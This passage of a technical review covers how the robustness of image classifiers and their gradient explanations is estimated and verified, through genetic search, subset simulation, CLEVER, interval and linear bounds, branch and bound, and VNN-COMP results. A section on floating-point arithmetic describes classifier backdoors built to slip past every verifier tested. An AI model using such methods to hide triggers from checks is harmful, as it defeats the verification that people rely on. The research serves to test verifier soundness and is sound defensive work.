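The algorithm also searches for the opposite failure, in which the label changes but the map stays the same. It selects for misclassification until more than half the population is misclassified, then selects for maps similar to the original.

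The paper makes the probability of selection proportional to fitness, which would give misclassified images a negative probability, so an implementation has to shift or cut off the fitness values. When the discrepancy is one divided by the correlation, it is negative for reversed maps. The search therefore selects against them, and the lowest correlations it finds may not be the lowest in the ball.

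Huang and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with plain sampling at 500,000 samples each, using mean squared error as the objective and averaging over 100 images:

| Dataset (inputs) | Method | Mean squared error | Max-sensitivity | Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1,024) | Plain sampling | 0.271 | 15.2 | 2.77 |
| | Genetic algorithm | 1.549 | 36.1 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072) | Plain sampling | 0.589 | 38.5 | 40.2 |
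| | Genetic algorithm | 42.4 | 328 | 315 |
| CelebA (12,288) | Plain sampling | 0.013 | 11.3 | 3.56 |
| | Genetic algorithm | 3.204 | 192 | 65.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the genetic algorithm found a mean squared error 72 times larger than plain sampling did. Squaring exaggerates this gap. The factor is 8.5, the square root of 72, when measured by max-sensitivity, which is an unsquared distance. The max-sensitivity factor is 2.4 on MNIST and 17 on CelebA, so it grows with the number of inputs, as the linear example suggests it should, although the networks and radii also differ.

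Even the larger numbers are lower bounds, because a search can settle without having found the maximum. On a CelebA image, the search settled after about 300 generations, and a population of more than 500 made little difference. The comparison also includes no gradient-based search, so it doesn't show which kind of search gets closer to the maximum.

Computing the maps takes most of the time. On an Nvidia A100 processor, 1,000 maps for CIFAR-10 took 0.09 seconds with gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel values) and 294 seconds with LIME. Over 500 generations, that comes to 45 seconds per image for gradient × input and 41 hours for LIME. Computation also limits such searches outside images. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) compares ways of searching for unstable explanations of text, but leaves out texts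 of 100 words or more because they would need too much computation.

For LIME and SHAP, the genetic algorithm found maps with almost no correlation to the original on all three datasets. Computing each map from 500 masked copies instead of 50 did not help. The superpixels cause part of the weakness, because a perturbation can change how the program divides the image. When Huang and colleagues kept the original division, the lowest correlation they found for LIME rose from 0.00007 to 0.36 on MNIST, but only from 0.0001 to 0.0004 on CIFAR-10.

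Integrated Gradients did best among four gradient-based methods on each of four CIFAR-10 architectures. But its lowest correlations still averaged 0.12 or less, far below 0.4, the cut-off under which a map counts as inconsistent.

### Subset simulation

SAFARI also estimates the probability that a random perturbation produces a bad map. Plain sampling can do this when bad maps are common, but a probability of one in a billion takes billions of draws. Subset simulation breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. If $F_1 \supset F_2 \supset \dots \supset F_m$ are regions of the ball with increasingly strict conditions, then

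$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\prod_{i=2}^{m} P(F_i \mid F_{i-1}).$$

The method first draws $N$ random images and keeps the 10% with the largest discrepancies. The smallest discrepancy among these becomes the threshold for the next region. The method then starts random walks (Markov chains) from the kept images. Each walk makes small random changes and rejects any step that leaves the region. After 250 steps, the walks supply $N$ new images inside the region, and the method again keeps the top 10%. Five such reductions reach an event with probability $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000.

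Huang and colleagues report how many samples each method needs for the same relative error, averaged over 10 images:

| Dataset | Failure | $\ln P$ | Subset simulation | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Map changes, label holds | −12.25 | 15,000 | $1.13 \times 10^{7}$ |
| MNIST | Label changes, map holds | −24.63 | 27,500 | $1.34 \times 10^{12}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | Map changes, label holds | −0.79 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
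| CIFAR-10 | Label changes, map holds | −33.54 | 40,000 | $7.22 \times 10^{15}$ |
| CelebA | Map changes, label holds | −31.43 | 35,000 | $9.29 \times 10^{14}$ |
| CelebA | Label changes, map holds | −70.71 | 80,000 | $4.68 \times 10^{31}$ |

The third row is a tie, although the paper says that subset simulation needs fewer samples in all six cases. In that row the failure covers about 45% of the ball ($e^{-0.79}$), so it is not a rare event that needs splitting into more likely ones. Elsewhere the paper gives an average of −18.63 for the same failure over 100 CIFAR-10 images, so these averages depend heavily on the images and settings.

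The counts for subset simulation also appear to leave out the steps of the Markov chains. Each count is a multiple of 2,500, and the multiplier closely matches the number of tenfold reductions needed to reach the probability. But each step of a chain requires classifying another image and computing another map, and the paper's cost formula includes the number of steps as a factor. With 250 steps per sample, the first row comes to about 3.1 million evaluations instead of 15,000. Plain sampling needs 11.3 million, so the advantage shrinks from a factor of 750 to less than 4. For the rarest events the advantage is still very large, with about 19 million evaluations against $4.68 \times 10^{31}$ in the last row.

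The relative errors behind the table are probably too low as well, because they can be reproduced by assuming that the chains' samples are independent, and successive steps of a random walk are not. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) compares independent uniform draws with chains of small, medium and large changes, on four CIFAR-10 classifiers at a radius of 16/255. Its reference is the share of misclassified images among 2,000 uniform draws per image. Independent draws came closest to that share on every classifier. This result supports using independent draws to estimate how common a failure is, but not to find the worst one.

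As a check, Huang and colleagues ran 100 million plain draws on single images. Each estimate took 22 minutes for MNIST and 154 minutes for CIFAR-10. The two methods agreed closely on the MNIST image. But if $\ln P$ were −17, 100 million draws would contain only about four failures, so this check is not possible for values like −70. A reported value of −100 is only the point at which the program stops.

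A failure this rare can still exist. On 20 ImageNet photographs, with the large network Wide ResNet-50-2, subset simulation reached −100 for FullGrad, a method that combines gradient maps from all layers. But the genetic algorithm found maps whose correlation with the original averaged 0.315, which counts as inconsistent. In the linear example with 784 inputs, less than $e^{-300}$ of the ball produces even half of the largest possible fall, which shows how both results can be right.

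### Comparing training schemes

Huang and colleagues used both estimates to compare ways of training a network. One penalises large gradients, another penalises a large Hessian, and adversarial training adds perturbed images to the training data. The correlations and probabilities below are averages over 100 images and refer to maps that change while the label holds:

| Dataset | Training | Test accuracy | Lowest correlation found | $\ln P$ |
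|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.06 | −3.87 |
| | Gradient penalty | 98.9% | 0.10 | −15.69 |
| | Hessian penalty | 98.9% | 0.17 | −21.27 |
| | Adversarial | 98.9% | 0.21 | −28.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 87.8% | 0.02 | −18.63 |
| | Gradient penalty | 87.6% | 0.01 | −21.77 |
| | Hessian penalty | 77.9% | 0.08 | −99.20 |
| | Adversarial | 70.3% | 0.25 | −100 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 91.7% | 0.08 | −21.58 |
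| | Gradient penalty | 91.2% | 0.06 | −70.22 |
| | Hessian penalty | 90.4% | 0.09 | −100 |
| | Adversarial | 78.9% | 0.55 | −100 |

Adversarial training raised the lowest correlation the most on every dataset, but it lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.8 on CelebA. It also lowered the largest adversarial overlap found on CIFAR-10 from 42.58 to −0.67. The paper defines the overlap on probabilities, but values above 1 can only come from raw scores. A negative overlap means that the search typically found no misclassified image, though one may still exist.

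The two estimates can diverge widely. On CelebA, the Hessian penalty reduced the probability of a bad map from about four in ten billion to below $e^{-100}$, but the worst map found was hardly better, with its correlation rising only from 0.08 to 0.09. A few thousand random draws would probably have included no bad maps from either network, with or without the penalty.

Those results date from 2022. In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues used their gradient-based search and found that adversarial training lowered $R$ less than some alternatives did. They trained a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. $R$ was 0.61 with ordinary training, 0.21 with adversarial training, 0.11 with a curvature penalty and 0.10 with a larger learning rate. If the penalty term in $R$ is small, 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees between the maps, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. Accuracy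 was 77% with ordinary training and between 78% and 84% with the other three methods.

They also replaced ReLU with a smoother function after training. This reduced $R$ to 0.00, but accuracy also fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. A robustness estimate is therefore of little use without the classifier's accuracy.

### Extrapolating from the largest samples

Extreme-value statistics try to estimate a maximum that no draw has reached. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used them to build CLEVER, a score for how far an image can move before its predicted class might change. Let $g_j$ be the score of the predicted class minus that of class $j$. If the gradient of $g_j$ never has a norm above $L_j$ in the ball, then $g_j$ can fall by at most $L_j\|\delta\|$. Within that ball, the prediction therefore holds whenever

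$$\|\delta\|_p \le \min_j \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j}, \qquad L_j = \max_{x'} \|\nabla g_j(x')\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1 .$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, $q$ is 1, so the gradient norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In the two-pixel network, this sum is 2 for both gradients, $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The margin is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.25, which is the exact safe radius.

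In a large network $L_j$ is unknown. CLEVER draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points, computes the gradient norm at each point and keeps the largest from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these 500 maxima,

$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a ,$$

and uses the fitted end point $a$ as its estimate of $L_j$. A goodness-of-fit test rejected this distribution for almost none of the images. But a good fit to the sampled maxima doesn't show that the curve ends in the right place. In the example of the squared sum with 784 inputs, half a million draws reach only about a tenth of the maximum, and the fit would have to extrapolate over the remaining nine tenths.

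If CLEVER's score were a true lower bound, no attack could succeed with a perturbation smaller than the score. On ImageNet, when the target was the class the network considered least likely, an attack succeeded with a smaller one for 25% of images with Inception-v3 and 4% with ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Weng and colleagues describe the differences on Inception-v3 as fairly small. On one MNIST network, however, the score averaged 3.31, while the attack succeeded at an average distance of 2.35.

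In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He proposed placing a staircase function in front of an ordinary network to round each pixel to one of 255 levels. The network works almost as before, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the edges of the steps. Random points almost never land on an edge, so CLEVER would find only zero gradients and give the network an extremely high robustness score.

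A staircase function violates CLEVER's assumption that the function has no sudden jumps, but Goodfellow showed that replacing the jumps with very steep ramps has nearly the same effect. Rounding errors can also erase gradients, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for designers who can see the whole network. These designers can keep the staircase when computing outputs but treat it as if it left the image unchanged when computing gradients. Weng and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a DenseNet-121 network, after either reducing the colour depth to 3 bits or applying JPEG compression. For a random target class, the score fell from 0.356 to 0.262 with reduced colour depth and to 0.278 with JPEG compression, so neither transformation made the network falsely appear robust.

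This only deals with masking that the user knows about, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. It also doesn't turn the estimate into a bound.

The reply also introduced a second-order version of CLEVER, which samples the norm of the Hessian. Weng and colleagues used it only for predictions, but the largest Hessian norm in the ball also limits how fast a gradient map can change. For a smooth network, the same samples could therefore estimate the worst-case change in the explanation.

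This fails even for an ordinary ReLU network with no added staircase, for the reason Goodfellow gave. The network's gradient is already a staircase, so the Hessian is zero at almost every random point, and the estimated change in the map would be zero however large the jumps are.

### Adaptive sampling

CLEVER is still the example of extreme-value estimation in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of ways to estimate how fast a network's output can change. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, take a different approach and concentrate the draws where large gradients seem likely. They divide the input space into regions and give each the score

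$$s_{max} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{n}}\; s_\sigma ,$$

where $s_{max}$ is the largest gradient norm found there, $n$ the number of draws in the region, $t$ the number of draws overall, $s_\sigma$ the variance of the norms and $c$ a constant. The next draw goes to the region with the highest score, which favours regions with large or varied gradients and those with few draws. At increasing intervals, the algorithm cuts the highest-scoring region in half along its longest side. It reports the largest norm it has found and does not extrapolate, so apart from rare errors in how software computes gradients at the kinks of a ReLU, the result is always a lower bound.

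At 60,000 draws, this adaptive method came closer to the true maximum than uniform sampling did. Dividing the space evenly into 128 regions made almost no difference. On small untrained networks, 50,000 adaptive draws gave estimates close to the exact values from a solver called LipMIP. Within 60 seconds, the adaptive method could process networks of 704 neurons, compared with 192 for LipMIP and 576 for LipSDP, which computes a guaranteed upper bound. LipSDP's bounds were loose, and on one MNIST network its bound was at least 356% above the sampled value.

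These networks are far smaller than an image classifier, and the splitting strategy is hard to extend to images. In the 60,000-draw comparison, the interval between cuts doubled each time, which allows 15 cuts in total. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so at least 769 of them would never have their range cut.

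## Computing verified bounds on the prediction

Unlike sampling and search, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in the perturbation ball. If the bound is positive, every image in the ball keeps its predicted label. Most measurements of explanation change count only images that keep their label, so a positive bound means that this condition excludes no image in the ball. Researchers developed the main verification techniques (interval bound propagation, linear relaxation, and branch and bound) for class scores before extending them to explanations.

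### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation carries a range for every number in the network from the input to the output. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, each pixel starts with the range from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$. For a layer that computes $Wx + b$, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, give the rule

$$\underline{z} = \max(0,W)\,\underline{x} + \min(0,W)\,\overline{x} + b, \qquad \overline{z} = \max(0,W)\,\overline{x} + \min(0,W)\,\underline{x} + b,$$

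where a line below a symbol marks the low end of a range and a line above it the high end. Positive weights take the low end of their input to compute the low end of the output, and negative weights take the high end. A ReLU simply replaces any negative end with zero.

In the two-pixel network, the predicted class has the score $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$ and the other class has a constant score of 0.5. With $x_1$ between 0.3 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0 and 0.4, the calculation runs as follows:

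1. $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0.3 and 1.1, and $x_1 - x_2$ between −0.1 and 0.7.
2. The ReLUs leave the range of the sum alone and change that of the difference to 0 to 0.7.
3. The score therefore lies between 0.3 and 1.8, and the margin between −0.2 and 1.3.

The true margin lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the bound is valid but does not certify the prediction. A score of 0.3 would require $x_2$ to be 0 in one unit and at least 0.3 in the other. No single image can meet both conditions, but the intervals do not capture the fact that the two units share a pixel.

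An equivalent form of the rule multiplies the centres of the ranges by $W$ and their half-widths by $|W|$, the matrix of absolute weights. Computing the bounds therefore takes about as much work as classifying two images, even in the worst case.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the pixels. The best-known version is CROWN, from 2018. ReLUs are the only obstacle in a ReLU network, because everything else is already linear. If the input $z$ to a ReLU is always positive or always negative in the ball, the ReLU is linear there too. If it ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the unit is undecided, and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

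$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

To bound the margin from below, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each undecided ReLU with its lower line where the unit raises the margin and its upper line where the unit reduces it. This gives a linear function of the pixels, whose minimum over the ball is easy to compute.

Only one unit in the two-pixel network is undecided, with $l = -0.1$ and $u = 0.7$. CROWN sets $\alpha$ to 1 when $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and to 0 otherwise, so here the lower line is $x_1 - x_2$ itself. This gives

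$$f(x) \ge (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1 \ge 0.6 .$$

The margin is at least 0.1, which is the exact answer. The shared pixel $x_2$ cancels.

For any $\alpha$, the score is at least $(1+\alpha)x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2$, so the bound on the margin is $0.3\alpha - 0.2$. This is positive only if $\alpha$ exceeds 2/3, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is no better than the interval bound. A later method, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound still holds if the optimisation stops early, although it is looser.

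Linear relaxation is not always exact. In the same network, it gives an upper bound of 1.45 on the score, while the true maximum is 1.4 and the interval bound is 1.8.

It also takes more computation than intervals, because the lines depend on $l$ and $u$ for every unit, and each of these bounds needs its own backward calculation. For $L$ layers of $n$ units, it takes on the order of $L^2 n^3$ operations, compared with $L n^2$ for intervals. The ratio is $Ln$, which is 1,750 for seven layers of 250 units. The number of operations still grows only polynomially with the size of the network, even in the worst case.

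### Bounding the difference of two scores

The other class in the two-pixel network has a constant score of 0.5, but in real classifiers a perturbation changes every class's score, so the method of comparing scores matters. Suppose the other class instead had the score $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) - 0.1$. The predicted class's score then ranges from 0.6 to 1.4 and the other's from 0.2 to 1.0, and both ranges are exact. Subtracting the highest score of the other class from the lowest score of the predicted class gives −0.4, which is negative and so does not certify that the prediction stays the same.

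These two extremes occur at different images. The predicted class scores lowest when $x_1$ is 0.3, and the other class scores highest at $(0.7, 0.4)$. If we subtract the scores first, the shared term $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)$ disappears and the margin is $\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2) + 0.1$. Plain intervals are then enough to prove that the margin is at least 0.1.

With intervals, the subtraction has to happen in the weights of the last layer, before the ranges reach it. Here those weights are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and their difference is $(0,1)$. A separate subtraction step after the last layer would not tighten the bound, because it would subtract output ranges that have already been computed. Linear relaxation avoids this problem because it merges consecutive linear steps automatically. A classifier with 100 classes needs 99 such differences, and the smallest of their lower bounds is the lower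 bound on the margin.

### Branch and bound

When one relaxation of the whole ball is too loose, a verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Put the whole problem on a list.
2. Take a problem from the list and search for an image that changes the label. If the search finds one, stop, because the prediction is not robust.
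3. Otherwise compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this part is finished.
4. If it is not, split the part in two and put both halves on the list.
5. If the list is empty, the prediction holds throughout the ball.

A split can divide a pixel's range or fix the sign of an undecided ReLU's input. De Palma and colleagues prefer to split ReLUs for images and other network inputs with many features.

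Suppose a verifier had used $\alpha = 0$ on the two-pixel network and obtained a lower bound of −0.2. It can then split the undecided unit into two cases. If $x_1 \geq x_2$, the score is exactly $2x_1$, which is at least 0.6. If $x_1 < x_2$, the unit outputs zero and the score is $x_1 + x_2$. This sum can be as low as 0.3 over the whole square, so the bound would still be −0.2 unless the verifier also uses the constraint $x_2 > x_1$.

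The β-CROWN method does this by adding a term $\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ with $\beta \ge 0$. In this half of the problem the term is never positive, so adding it can only lower the score:

$$f(x) \ge x_1 + x_2 + \beta(x_1 - x_2) = (1+\beta)x_1 + (1-\beta)x_2 .$$

At $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side is $2x_1$, which is again at least 0.6. Both halves now have a margin of at least 0.1, which completes the proof.

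Splitting pixels also works, even with intervals alone. If we cut the range of $x_2$ into slices of width $w$, the worst slice has a bound of $0.1 - w$, so the slices must be narrower than 0.1 wherever that worst case applies. Repeated halving needs seven slices, while the ReLU split needs only two parts.

In the worst case, the running time of branch and bound grows exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs, because $k$ of them can have $2^k$ combinations of signs. That is about a million combinations for 20 units and more than $10^{90}$ for 300. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. Branch and bound is complete given unlimited time, but in practice verifiers have a time limit and return "unknown" if they reach it.

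### What verifiers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Eight teams entered in 2025, when there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The best tools that year used graphics processors to compute linear bounds and run branch and bound, as did the best tools in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

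The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran thirteen tools on cloud machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it gave no wrong answers. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a gradient search and then CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It solved 46% of the instances, and about two thirds of its answers were counterexamples.

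Many of these benchmarks have nothing to do with images. They include networks for aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and databases, often with only a few inputs. The results of α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks for image classifiers are more informative here:

| Networks and images | Parameters | Time limit per instance | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected; MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s on average | 25 | 127 | 28 |
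| ResNets; CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet; TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers; CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised networks; traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16; ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A "solved" instance may therefore be a proof or a counterexample, and the tool solved 80% of the traffic-sign instances without proving any prediction robust. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks also exclude images that simple CROWN-type bounds could already certify, so a verifier could solve a larger share of ordinary test images than the table shows.

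The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of them let only a single pixel change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but more than a third of their instances remained unsolved at a radius of only 1/255. Transformers contain nonlinear operations that are harder than a ReLU to enclose between straight lines. In ReLU networks, difficulty depends more on the number of undecided units, which grows with the radius, than on total size.

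### Loose bounds and timeouts

A negative bound, such as the interval result of −0.2, is inconclusive unless a search also finds a counterexample. On deep networks, an interval bound can be too wide to be informative.

The half-widths grow because the rule multiplies them by absolute weights, so nothing cancels. A layer with 250 inputs and random weights with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/250}$, a common starting point for training, widens each range by a factor of about 18. A ReLU then halves a range centred on zero, so the net factor is about 9 per layer. After six such layers the factor is about 500,000, and a pixel radius of 0.01 has grown to a half-width of about 5,000. The scores themselves stay roughly the same size across layers, because positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Trained weights aren't random, but training only for accuracy doesn't penalize wide ranges.

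The usual remedy is to include interval bounds in the training objective, and this costs accuracy. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with such a method, MTL-IBP, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network. The results for the narrower networks were:

| Images | Radius | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
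| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image. When it timed out, it remained unknown whether the prediction was robust, so the true share of robust predictions in the top row is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider CIFAR-10 network at the same radius, the verifier proved 60.3% of predictions robust and timed out on 14.3%, so the true share is between 60.3% and 74.6%. Comparing only the proved shares makes the wider network look worse, although it may be more robust.

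In the competition, the benchmark had 60 instances from these networks, chosen to include many slow ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them and SuperSimple solved 11, all by finding counterexamples. Even networks trained for verification can therefore need extensive splitting.

### False proofs from software faults

Unlike a timeout, a fault in the verifier's code can go unnoticed, because it can produce a false proof that looks exactly like a valid one. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but when tools report conflicting results, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof receives the same 10 points as a valid one.

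In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, *SoundnessBench*, 2024). In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody has produced a counterexample to ACT's proofs, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack could find one. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Its transformer result needs independent confirmation.

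Zhou and colleagues built a test for this kind of error by hiding counterexamples in networks. They chose a perturbed image in advance and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the network robust to the perturbations that ordinary attacks find. Because these aims conflict, the training reused perturbations from several recent rounds to keep the network robust to them. They then discarded any hidden counterexample that a stronger attack could find. If a verifier reports a proof of robustness for an image that still has a hidden counterexample, the result is wrong.

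Their collection has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed faults in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The 2026 competition included a newer version with 60 instances. Five tools proved the same 14 instances. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples but gave one wrong answer, Vibecheck found 39 with no wrong answers, and NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

Another benchmark turns logic formulas with known answers into small ReLU networks. On its 100 instances, SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA received one. Across the whole regular track, NeuralSAT had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and Agate had 955. Agate's developer traced part of the problem to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so not every penalty was for a false proof.

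Passing such tests doesn't prove that a verifier is correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof for part of a verifier's code, but it covers only the component of VeRAPAk that divides up the problem. A more general approach is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

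### Floating-point arithmetic

Even a verifier without bugs may prove a bound that does not hold for the deployed network. The verifier usually models a network that computes with real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds after every operation. Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ gives 0, while $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$ gives 1. The order can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together.

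Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to hide backdoors in an MNIST classifier. They added units that compute sums like the one above and change the prediction when the result indicates a particular precision or order. On a graphics processor, one such network classified 0.11% of test images correctly when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given batches of ten.

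They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 images. Every configuration missed the precision-dependent backdoor and the hardest of the three order-dependent ones, although none of the eight environments they tested triggered that order-dependent one. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network doesn't use it. Intervals with outward rounding give a valid bound if they follow the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed network, but many systems don't fix that order.

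These networks were built to mislead verifiers, with weights as large as $2^{24}$ in some cases, so they don't show how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary classifiers. Still, small discrepancies matter when the margin is close to zero. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026, the rules have required the perturbed image to lie exactly inside the allowed region. If the network's output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample isn't penalized, but it doesn't invalidate another tool's proof either. For an ordinary network, a verified margin of 0.1 is reassuring because it is far above this tolerance, unlike a margin of 0.00001.

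Verifying the network's actual program code would close this gap in principle. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs with known answers, including networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so more than one in five verdicts were wrong. The verifiers also performed poorly on anything larger than a single layer.

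### Proofs about selected images

Izza and Marques-Silva object that even if the software and arithmetic are sound, the results don't show a classifier to be robust, because researchers choose which images to test. Their argument applies to any classifier of real-valued inputs that predicts at least two classes. On the straight line between two inputs with different predictions, the prediction must change at some point, and every ball around that point, however small, contains inputs that the classifier assigns to different classes. The classifier is therefore not robust at that point, however robust it appears elsewhere.

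Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate this with a one-feature classifier that switches class at about 0.6946. The closest training example is at 0.7, so a test on the training data would find every prediction robust for radii up to about 0.0054. But at the switching point, an arbitrarily small perturbation can change the class. They conclude that evaluations such as VNN-COMP are misguided and that nobody can certify the robustness of a classifier.

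The argument is correct about robustness at every possible input, but a verifier only checks robustness within a given region. In the two-pixel network, the two classes have equal scores at $(0.25, 0)$, so the prediction is not robust there, but the proof for the ball around $(0.5, 0.2)$ remains valid. Any useful classifier must have a boundary between its classes, so fragile points are not in themselves a defect. It matters more whether real images lie close to the boundary.

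Each proof covers its whole ball with certainty, but the share of images that have a proof is a statistical estimate. If the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are a random sample of the images the classifier will receive, the estimate is 66.0%, with a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point. Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this argument and respond that a sample may misrepresent the inputs a system will later receive, and that an unlikely input can still occur. Both points are fair, and they apply equally to the sampled and searched results on explanations, which are averages over about 100 images.

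A user who needs an answer for one image can avoid the problem by running the verifier on that image. Izza and Marques-Silva themselves see such verifiers as useful for computing explanations, by repeatedly checking which pixels must stay fixed to preserve a prediction.

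## Computing verified bounds on a gradient explanation

A proof that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball does not bound how far the map can change. In the two-pixel network, the margin stays at or above 0.1 at radius 0.2, yet the gradient jumps from $(2,0)$ to $(1,1)$ in one corner of the square. To bound the map, Wicker and colleagues extended interval bound propagation to the backward computation that produces the gradient.

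### Ranges for every gradient entry

Backpropagation starts at the output and works towards the pixels. At each layer it multiplies by the slopes of the activation functions and then by the weights:

$$d^{(k-1)} = W^{(k)\top}\left(\sigma'(z^{(k)}) \odot d^{(k)}\right).$$

Here $z^{(k)}$ holds the inputs to the activation function $\sigma$ in layer $k$, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $d^{(0)}$ is the gradient map. If the map explains a class score, the calculation starts with 1 for that class and 0 for the others, so only the slopes depend on the image. For a ReLU network, the bound takes four steps:

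1. Carry the pixel ranges forward and record the range of the input to every ReLU.
2. Give a ReLU the slope 1 if its range is entirely positive, 0 if it is entirely negative, and the range 0 to 1 if it is undecided.
3. Work backwards with ranges in place of numbers. For a product of two ranges, keep the smallest and largest of the four products of their end points.
4. Read off a lower and an upper limit for each pixel's gradient. Together these limits form a box that contains every gradient in the ball.

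Smooth activation functions need more care in step 2. The slope of tanh, for example, peaks at zero, so checking only the two ends of a range that spans zero would miss the largest slope.

In the two-pixel network at radius 0.2, the first ReLU is always active and has slope 1. The second is undecided, so its slope $s$ lies between 0 and 1. The gradient is

$$(1,1) + s\,(1,-1) = (1+s,\; 1-s),$$

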